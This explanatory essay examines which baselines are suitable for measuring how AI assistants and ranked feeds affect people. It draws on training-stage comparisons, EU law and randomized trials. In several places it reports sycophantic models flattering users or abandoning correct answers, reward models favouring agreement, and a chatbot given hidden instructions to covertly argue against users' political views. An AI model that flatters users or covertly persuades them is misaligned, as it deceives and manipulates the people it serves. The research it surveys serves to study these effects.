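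The 78.4 percent figure may depend as much on the test as on the model. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested other models and found nearly the opposite. Their pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user objected, and every later version changed its answers more often. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a plain objection, while Yang and colleagues used written answers and four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Neither format is natural for a model that has not learned to converse.

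Yao and colleagues also found that pretrained models already shift toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shift further when the suggestion is attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. So removing all the later training would not stop the woman's confidence in her plan from influencing a model's answers.

An instruction-tuned model that hasn't yet had preference training can hold a conversation, so it avoids the problem of format. But it may be nearly as sycophantic as the preference-trained model. Yang and colleagues compared the two versions in three model families on the three tests. In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned version's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of the preference-trained version's, and preference training raised the score in only four.

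Other tests show larger effects. Yang and colleagues found increases of 2 to 4 points in OLMo 3 7B, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the same stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that the effect of a user's stated stance on a larger OLMo model rose from 19 to 42 points. The tests probably measure different kinds of agreement, so a baseline may look harmless on one test but not on another.

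Preference training also doesn't always involve anyone's approval. For 125,000 of OLMo 3's training pairs, the developers had a large model write the preferred answer and a very small model write the rejected one, without asking anybody which was better. A comparison with the earlier stage would measure the effect of that recipe rather than the effect of training a model to please people.

The best baseline for isolating the effect of tuning for approval or return visits would be a version of the assistant trained without that tuning. The developer would repeat the usual training but reward accuracy and safety instead of signals such as thumbs-up ratings and how often people come back. This is difficult because people who rate answers for accuracy may still favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged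 a right one. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of these questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to those that corrected the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, and conjecture that this bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answers. A developer could use independent raters or subtract points for agreement. Subtracting points requires software that can detect agreement reliably, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement.

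A frozen older version is useful mainly for keeping an experiment steady. Generative AI systems change quickly through model updates, as Slaughter and May (2026) point out, so the control condition in a long trial could change partway through, much as Facebook's ranking did in 2020. But the older version was tuned too, so if both versions encourage the woman equally, that shows only that the updates made no difference, and both may be flattering her. If she kept the old version for years, she would also miss improvements unrelated to flattery.

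### Changing the information or the topic

Turning off memory changes only the information the model has about the user. Suppose the model has stored a note that she dislikes her boss. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) offers a way to test whether such a note affects the answer. Researchers collect an answer with all the information present, then remove one item and collect four more answers. The item counts as influential if removing it changes the answer in the relevant way.

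Comparing a model's answers with and without memory requires several of each, because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. If it encourages a user 64 percent of the time regardless of what it remembers, two answers will disagree 46 percent of the time (2 × 0.64 × 0.36). A person who asks once with memory and once without could easily mistake chance for personalization.

In a study of persuasion, a conversation on an unrelated topic is a suitable baseline. Half the participants might discuss the café and half might discuss gardening, with the same assistant, before everyone answers questions about their plans. If a friendly chat makes people bolder, it does so in both groups and doesn't bias the comparison. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) instead compared a neutral agent with two manipulative ones, so all three groups got help with the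 same kinds of decision. The neutral agent could still have had a habit of flattery from its training.

Comparing an assistant with web search, or with no assistant, measures the effects of much more than flattery. A woman who decides against opening the café after asking an assistant may have learned what commercial rents are. Search has also become less distinct from an assistant, since Google and Bing now put generated summaries in their results, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) note in *Between search and platform*. Researchers who want to compare an assistant with a list of links would have to remove those summaries. If participants have used assistants for years, taking the assistant away gives only a switch-off baseline, because they may keep habits and beliefs they picked up from it.

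### What people can turn off

The settings available in late 2026 cover only a few of these candidates. OpenAI's ChatGPT lets users turn memory off or start a temporary chat, which does not appear in their history or add to memory. Since 27 August 2026, users have also been able to choose whether a temporary chat can use existing memories, their standing instructions and connected services. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the non-personalized version was the default at launch.

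According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a user has to decide before the first message whether a temporary chat will be personalized, and can't change the setting later. Even without personalization, safety features may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and may shape later answers.

Google's Gemini assistant has a feature called Personal Intelligence, which Google describes as on by default in new chats. Users can turn it off for a chat or select "Try without personalization" to get a new version of an answer. This makes a rough comparison easy, though the two answers may differ by chance. Turning the feature off in one chat also doesn't stop Google from using that chat to personalize others. Users need a temporary chat for that.

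The Firefox browser offers something closer to no assistant. Firefox 148, which Mozilla released on 24 February 2026 according to The Hacker News' *Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), has a single switch that blocks the browser's current and future AI features. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* explains that these include translations, link previews and a sidebar chatbot, and that the choice survives updates. The switch covers only newer features, which Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* distinguishes from older machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalizes. The woman could still open an assistant's website in an ordinary tab.

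These controls let her turn off personalization, or the browser's AI features altogether, but they don't change how a developer trained the model. If preference training made an assistant more encouraging about cafés, it would be just as encouraging in an unpersonalized temporary chat, unless its memories of her had been strengthening or weakening the effect.

### Does the DSA reach a generated answer?

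On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

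According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, the DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", so a written answer can count as a search result. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can respond with or without searching the web.

Article 38 of the DSA requires an option without profiling, but only where a service uses a recommender system. The DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritize information, including in response to a search. The definition mentions only platforms, but Article 38 expressly covers search engines, so it would be odd to read the definition as excluding them.

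If the woman's question leads ChatGPT to look up café failure rates, software has to select which web pages to use and cite, which looks like prioritizing information. The written answer is a harder case. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) observes that the answer is a synthesis and not a ranked list, so it is less obvious what the system has put first. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the law scholar Marco Bassini writes that it is still unclear when a chatbot contains a recommender system.

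An answer that involves no search is the least likely to fall under Article 38. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports the view that the designation doesn't cover most conversation, though the full decision was not public at the time. Vermeulen and Lemoine see no sign that the decision separates ChatGPT's functions, and think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But a duty to assess risks would not require OpenAI to offer an alternative version. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even without web access, ChatGPT works as a search engine because it answers the same kinds of questions from information in its training data. This reasonably describes how people use it, but it stretches the legal definition, which requires searches of, in principle, all websites.

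So Article 38 probably applies to the selection of sources, but whether it applies to the wording of the answer is unsettled. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that using memories from earlier sessions should count as profiling, and that letting users turn memory off and use temporary chats could satisfy the article. It is less clear whether using what the woman reveals within a conversation counts as profiling. Using the savings figure she has just typed looks like following her instructions, while inferring from her tone that she is anxious and adjusting the advice to suit looks more like evaluating her.

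Even a broad reading of Article 38 would not guarantee a user a non-optimizing assistant. A model tuned to win the average user's approval could comply without using any information about the individual user, just as a list of the most engaging videos can.

### "Otherwise" in the AI Act

Another EU law, the AI Act, contains a counterfactual. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique materially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

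The article doesn't specify which alternative "otherwise" refers to. Suppose a trial finds that 60 percent of people planning to open a café go ahead after talking to an assistant that uses a manipulative technique, compared with 45 percent after talking to the same assistant without the technique and 50 percent with no assistant. The technique adds 15 percentage points, while the assistant as a whole adds 10. The 15-point difference seems the better measure because the ban targets the technique. A company could reply that the 10-point difference is the right one because its customers would otherwise have had no assistant.

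A trial also can't identify which people were affected. In this one, at least 15 of every 100 people opened a café because of the technique, but they can't be told apart from those who would have opened one anyway. To show that a particular woman was among those affected, a lawyer would need other evidence, such as messages showing that she had been about to drop the idea.

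## What have experiments on assistants found against their baselines?

Most randomized trials of AI assistants compare one version of a chatbot with another. In these trials, openly persuasive chatbots have changed people's opinions considerably, and flattering ones have left people more certain they were right. Giving a chatbot a memory has made little difference. Fewer trials include a group without a chatbot, and these sometimes lead to a different conclusion about the same technology.

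### Hidden and open persuasion

A company could try to influence its users' politics by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this might work. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

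In one of three groups, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

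| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same chatbot without the instructions | Conversation about autumn |
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

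The hidden argument rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the first group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page to create more openings.

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people the message never reached. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the chance of having a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also much shorter, typically with 54 words about basic income in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

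Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a hidden one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive conversations kept only 36 to 42 percent of their effect after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall to about 0.14, twice the hidden effect per person reached. The tenfold difference in the table also reflects how rarely a hidden campaign has an opportunity to persuade, so it probably exaggerates how much weaker the hidden arguments were.

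Neither comparison measures how an ordinary chatbot affects opinions. If the underlying models had made everyone more favorable to basic income over the eight weeks, all three groups would have shifted together. The experiment estimates how much more a company could shift opinions by discreetly changing the instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not test.

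People in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than those who used the ordinary chatbot throughout to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and they were less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11).

### Personal information and memory

To measure how much personal information adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, a researcher has to compare two persuasive chatbots, only one of which has that information. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison in experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Some chatbots received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some versions also used details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points to the change in opinion on a 100-point scale (95 percent interval 0.22 to 0.64).

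Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Comparing a personalized chatbot with no conversation would have combined these influences, and a reader might have attributed the total to personalization.

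The assistants in these experiments had little personal information compared with what an assistant can learn over months. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile from a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

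People noticed the difference, but personalization did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. Closeness rose from day to day in all three groups, including the one without personalization. The number of personal details that people revealed also rose in every group, though somewhat faster with memory.

Switching off only a chatbot's memory is hard, as one result shows. After the first day, people in the memory group were 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, even though there had been no earlier conversations to remember that day. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the personalized chatbots also had instructions on how to personalize, which the control chatbot lacked. A better baseline would have kept the instructions and left the memory empty.

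A longer trial also found little effect of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 people in the United Kingdom talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, some with memory on and others with it off. People rated how much the chatbot remembered about them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging they found the chatbot, or on their emotional or social health. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool towards friend, by 3 points out of 100.

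*MEM-STRESS* (2026) is a field study of a stress-management chatbot. Only people whose version had a memory that drew on a wearable device praised the chatbot's memory or use of data, but they rated its recommendations about the same as the control group did.

These trials make it unlikely that memory has a large effect within a few weeks. They provide little evidence about assistants that have accumulated years of information or can read a person's email.

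### Agreeable and less agreeable models

Experiments on flattery usually compare a more agreeable model with a less agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot. Half, chosen at random, got a chatbot that endorsed their behavior about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that did not. People who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95 percent interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75).

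The effects were larger (about 2.1 and 1.3 points) when another 804 people read answers about invented disputes and imagined themselves in the user's place. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them.

These results show that the two chatbots had different effects, but not which of them changed people's minds. In the experiment with invented disputes, the less agreeable answers agreed with human readers that the user was in the wrong, so they could have made people doubt themselves. Suppose people rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right after talking to the flattering chatbot, and 4 after talking to the less agreeable one. A third group that talked about something unrelated would help show whether the flattering chatbot raised the ratings, the less agreeable one lowered them, or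 both.

| Rating after an unrelated conversation | Effect of the flattering chatbot | Effect of the less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The two chatbots differ by 1 point in every row. In the bottom row, the flattering chatbot left people as they were, and the other made them reconsider. That result would still be a reason to prefer the less agreeable chatbot for advice about a quarrel, but it wouldn't show that flattery had distorted anyone's judgment.

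Some evidence from politics resembles the bottom row. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to strengthen some people's political views, tried to weaken others', and discussed a nonpolitical topic with a third group. Attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect. This may be because people already hold their political opinions about as firmly as they can, whereas someone who is unsure whether she treated her sister badly has more room to be persuaded that she was right.

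Summaries of a study can easily leave out the comparison it made, as two descriptions of another study, by Rathje and colleagues (2025), show. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models in the study had no effect on attitudes to four polarizing political issues, though models explicitly instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study as evidence that one conversation with a sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model instructed to flatter differs from the one most people use.

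Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one they tried to make neutral. A standard model tends to flatter even without being told to, so they used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The people with chatbots discussed personal problems with them 12 times over three weeks.

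People who used the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their contact with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, but they did not spend less time with others.

The neutral chatbot helps separate the effect of agreement from that of criticism, but using it isn't the same as having no chatbot. The researchers measured satisfaction with social contact during the three weeks, but the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys. So the flattering chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it. The effect is also small, and the researchers chose problems in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was likely to matter most.

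### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation, then measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

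Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could show whether voice affected people differently from text, but not whether either was better or worse than no chatbot. If four weeks of use had raised everyone's loneliness by 5 points, the differences between versions would have been zero.

People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more. A no-chatbot group would have allowed a fairer comparison, as long as people in it didn't use one anyway.

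Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to having such a group in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services and checked whether people had used their ChatGPT accounts on other devices. In the fourteen-day group, 81 percent of those who completed the last survey of the period had fully complied.

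Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group (p = 0.03), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. People also reported more in-person contact. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

Most of these people had used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. This may explain part of the result, although only 7.7 percent of the written answers mentioned it.

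The evidence has some weaknesses. The participants knew which group they were in. Also, 86 percent of the fourteen-day group completed the last survey of the period, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. If the loneliest people in one group were especially likely to drop out, the comparison would be misleading. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

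The one-day group is a baseline of almost normal use. The comparison tests the effect of switching an assistant off, so it doesn't show how lonely the same people would have been if they had never used one. Loneliness was still lower in the fourteen-day group two weeks after people could use AI again, so the break may have changed some habits, though only 442 people answered that follow-up survey.

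### People who won't work without AI

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. People who need an assistant for work or rely on one for company might refuse, and a break could affect them most. A similar problem has disrupted the best-known experiments on AI and programming.

In early 2025, the research nonprofit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. METR (2025) was concerned that people would conclude that AI tools weren't generally useful, when the result applied only to developers of this kind using the tools of that period.

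A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR's later figures point in the opposite direction from its earlier ones, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saved. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

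Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40, so it saves 26 percent overall. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 tasks is (60 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 70, or about 16 percent. The random draw makes the comparison fair for those 70 tasks, but the trial doesn't measure the saving on the 30 left out.

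Random assignment did not make the comparison within the trial fully reliable either. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long the original task took. Lower pay may have contributed to the reluctance to work without AI, since developers earned $50 an hour in the second trial and $150 in the first.

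METR has suggested shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks best suited to AI, but might not resemble their usual work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from choosing tasks selectively, though even fewer might take part if they risked having to work entirely without AI.

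Researchers could also replace the no-AI condition with an older assistant, since developers might accept last year's tools for half of their tasks. However, that comparison would measure a year's progress, not what AI as a whole contributes.

The same difficulty could affect other kinds of research. Zhao and colleagues expect that studying AI by introducing it to new users will become harder because fewer people will be new to it. They recommend trials that temporarily take AI away from existing users, but those trials need users who are willing to stop. Both ways of creating a no-AI group may therefore become harder at the same time.

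### Different baselines, different answers

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows why it can be worth the effort to find such a group. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to flatter them more.

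Even the ordinary chatbot flattered users, giving 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push these people further apart. With the extra flattery, choices converged less, but they were not significantly further apart than when people decided alone.

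The results from the no-chatbot group suggest that extra flattery reduces a benefit of getting advice. A comparison of only the two chatbots would have suggested that it drives people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think people discount the flattery they expect but still learn from the information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. This may not carry over to a quarrel with a sister, where there are fewer facts to learn and the user chooses which ones to tell the chatbot.

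The baseline also affects whether people seem to like flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already give them.

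The table gives three more cases. The persuasion figures come from Hackenburg and colleagues, and those for emotional conversations come from Kirk and colleagues. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the studies of companion chatbots.

| What people did | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to GPT-4o while it tried to persuade them | No persuasive conversation | About 10 points of persuasion |
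| | A 200-word message by the same model | About 3 points more |
| Discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for four weeks | Discussed politics with it for four weeks | Emotional health slightly worse (−0.06 standard deviations) |
| | Had one conversation at the start of the month | No detectable difference (+0.01) |
| Talked to a companion chatbot | Watched YouTube or wrote a journal | Loneliness fell more |
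| | Texted another person every day | Loneliness fell less |

For persuasion, the right baseline depends on what a campaign would do otherwise. If it could publish the 200-word message instead, a conversation would gain it about 3 points per person, not 10. A campaign choosing between chatbots and television needs a comparison with advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But these were survey experiments, and the trial by Velez and colleagues suggests that few people would start such a conversation on their own.

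In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations looked harmful when compared with conversations about politics. Compared with the one-conversation group, emotional conversations seemed to have no effect, and talking about politics seemed to help a little. The researchers lean toward the second reading, and describe a possible missed benefit instead of direct harm. However, they did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so that comparison is less reliable.

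The two results on companion chatbots come from different studies, and people in the texting study had briefly met their human partners in person, which may have helped. The results are still easy to reconcile, because a companion chatbot may be better for someone than spending the evening watching videos alone but worse than texting a friend.

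## Can the same baseline serve measurement and user choice?

A platform can offer a chronological feed both as an experimental condition and as a user setting, but the same group of users can't easily serve both purposes. The platform can partly solve this problem by letting everyone choose and randomizing something that influences the choice, such as who gets a reminder that the option exists.

### Where the requirements conflict

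| | For measurement | For user choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the feed | Randomly assigned people | Anyone who wants it |
| Leaving | As rare as possible | Free at any time |
| Changes to the feed | None during the study, or dated and documented | Regular improvements |
| Quality | Good enough that people stay | Good enough that people want it |
| Optimization | None, if the aim is to measure what ranking does | Welcome if it helps users |

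Suppose a platform assigns people to a chronological feed and 60 percent switch back to the ranked one within a week. Those who stay are probably unusual, so researchers would have to rely on the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to each feed, including those who switched. But if the chronological feed affects only the 40 percent who stay, that effect is 40 percent as large as it would be if everyone stayed, and researchers need about six times as many people to measure it equally well (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25).

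The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a brief for EU policymakers, argues against chronological feeds as the non-profiled option because they can encourage spam-like posting. It calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a "false choice" and suggests optimizing the non-profiled option for long-term user value, meaning what people want on reflection, as estimated for users in general.

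Its proposal would probably give people a better option but a less useful comparison. Suppose people spend 50 minutes a day on the default feed and 35 on the option. A year later, after improvements to the option, they spend 42 minutes on it. The gap has narrowed from 15 minutes to 8 even though the default hasn't changed, and an outsider who saw only the two gaps might conclude that the default had become less absorbing. Both feeds would also be optimizing by then, so comparing them would no longer show what ranking does.

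A company could also make the option worse on purpose. Say people rate the default feed 6 out of 10, a well-made chronological feed 6.5, and a chronological feed full of spam 4. If the company offers only the spam-filled version, it can truthfully report that people rate its default 2 points higher than the alternative. Few people will choose that version, and the company can then cite the low use as evidence of low demand for chronological feeds.

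It therefore seems better to separate measurement from user choice. A small random group would get a plain feed with fixed rules, and everyone would have access to an option that designers are free to improve. Comparing the option with the plain feed would also show whether the improvements had helped.

### Random reminders

An option that people choose freely can still help researchers measure the effect of ranking. In an encouragement design, researchers randomly encourage some people to do something that everyone is free to do. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes one on Facebook that tested whether getting more feedback makes people more active. The software collapsed the comment box under a person's posts for a randomly chosen share of that person's friends, who could still comment with slightly more effort.

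A platform could show a random half of its users a message about the non-profiled option, with a link to the switch. Suppose the reminder raises use of the option from 2 to 12 percent, and average daily use of the platform falls from 50 to 48.5 minutes. The effect on those who switched because of the reminder is:

effect of switching = difference in outcome ÷ difference in uptake

= (48.5 − 50) ÷ (0.12 − 0.02) = −1.5 ÷ 0.10 = −15 minutes a day

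For every 100 people who got the reminder, total use fell by 150 minutes a day. If all of that came from the 10 extra people who switched, each used the platform 15 minutes less a day on average.

Simply comparing people who chose the option with people who didn't would give a very different answer. The table shows one population that fits the figures above. Statisticians call the three groups always-takers, compliers and never-takers.

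| Type of person | Share | Minutes a day without the reminder | Minutes a day with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the option either way | 2% | 22 | 22 |
| Switches only after a reminder | 10% | 38 | 23 |
| Keeps the default either way | 88% | 52 | 52 |
| *Everyone* | 100% | 50 | 48.5 |

Among people who got the reminder, those using the option average about 23 minutes a day and the rest average 52. The 29-minute gap is almost twice the effect of switching, because the people who switched were already lighter users, averaging 38 minutes a day on the default feed.

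### What the formula assumes

The reminder must be sent at random and must change how many people use the option. It must also affect the outcome only by getting people to switch, as *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) explains, and this assumption is the most likely to fail here. If the reminder made people think about their habits and cut average use by half a minute without any switching, only 1 of the 1.5 minutes would be due to the option. The true effect of switching would be 10 minutes, but the formula would still give 15, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies any such error by ten.

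*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) shows that reminding people to sleep can increase their app use. A short-video service made a random group of users more likely to see videos reminding them to sleep. Assignment to that group raised app use by 2.18 percent. Among people who saw a reminder because of the assignment, app use rose by an estimated 13.51 percent and use at night by an estimated 93 percent. The 2.18 and 13.51 percent figures imply that the assignment caused about 16 in every 100 people to see a reminder (2.18 ÷ 13.51 = 0.16).

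To reduce this problem, a platform could send the other half of its users an equally prominent message about an unrelated setting, such as text size, so that both groups are interrupted. But the message about profiling might still make some people warier of the platform, even if they kept the default.

The formula also assumes that the reminder doesn't discourage anyone from using the option. This matters little in this example, since only 2 percent would use it without a reminder.

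Finally, one person's reminder must not affect anyone else. A woman who gets the message might mention it to her brother in the other group, which would reduce the difference in uptake. If she then posts less, her brother also has less to read. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) suggests private messages and a short delay between the offer and the treatment, so people have little chance to discuss the offer. These measures would limit discussion but not changes in what people post.

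Even if the assumptions hold, the 15-minute figure applies only to the 10 percent who switched because of the reminder. The other 88 percent are heavier users who might respond quite differently to a chronological feed. But for a regulator deciding whether to require a more visible switch, the people who would use the option if they knew about it may be the right ones to study.

### How many people a test needs

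An encouragement design needs a very large sample because most people ignore the reminder. Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and researchers want to estimate the effect of switching to within about 4 minutes either way. They would need about 800 people in each group if they could assign feeds directly and everyone complied, but about 80,000 in each group if they relied on the reminder.

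At $20 per person, the first experiment would cost $32,000 and the second $3.2 million. The Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* says that the team behind the five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X had budgeted $20 for each person who installed their browser extension. They planned to recruit 15,000 people, but recruitment was slower and more expensive than they had hoped, so even $20 may be too low.

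A platform can send 160,000 reminders for almost nothing and already records how long people use it. Effects on opinions would be harder to study. If switching shifted opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, as much as X's ranked feed shifted political opinions, the two halves would differ by only 0.012 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 110,000 completed surveys in each half for a good chance of detecting that difference.

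Randomizing the default requires far fewer people than using reminders. A platform could start a random group of new accounts on a chronological feed and the others on the ranked one, and let everyone switch. If 70 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second were using the chronological feed when researchers measured the outcome, the difference in uptake would be 68 percentage points, compared with 10 for reminders. About 1,700 people per group would then give as precise an estimate of the effect on daily use as 80,000 per group would with reminders.

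### Permanent holdouts

Such a group could become a permanent holdout that people are free to leave. In the EU, preventing them from leaving would probably conflict with their right to switch feeds under Article 27(3) of the DSA. That right complicates the experiment but doesn't rule it out.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run holdout experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and have an independent auditor check them. It expects publication to change how companies design their feeds, because companies that didn't change would have to publish results showing that new features had left users less satisfied than people who didn't get them. That is plausible if the published measures include satisfaction. If they cover only time spent and how many people return, a company could look good by making its feed harder to stop using.

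The institute's holdout groups would keep an older version of the service, so comparing them with other users would measure only the effect of design changes made since then. To measure the effect of ranking as a whole, the platform would also need a holdout group on a plain chronological feed.

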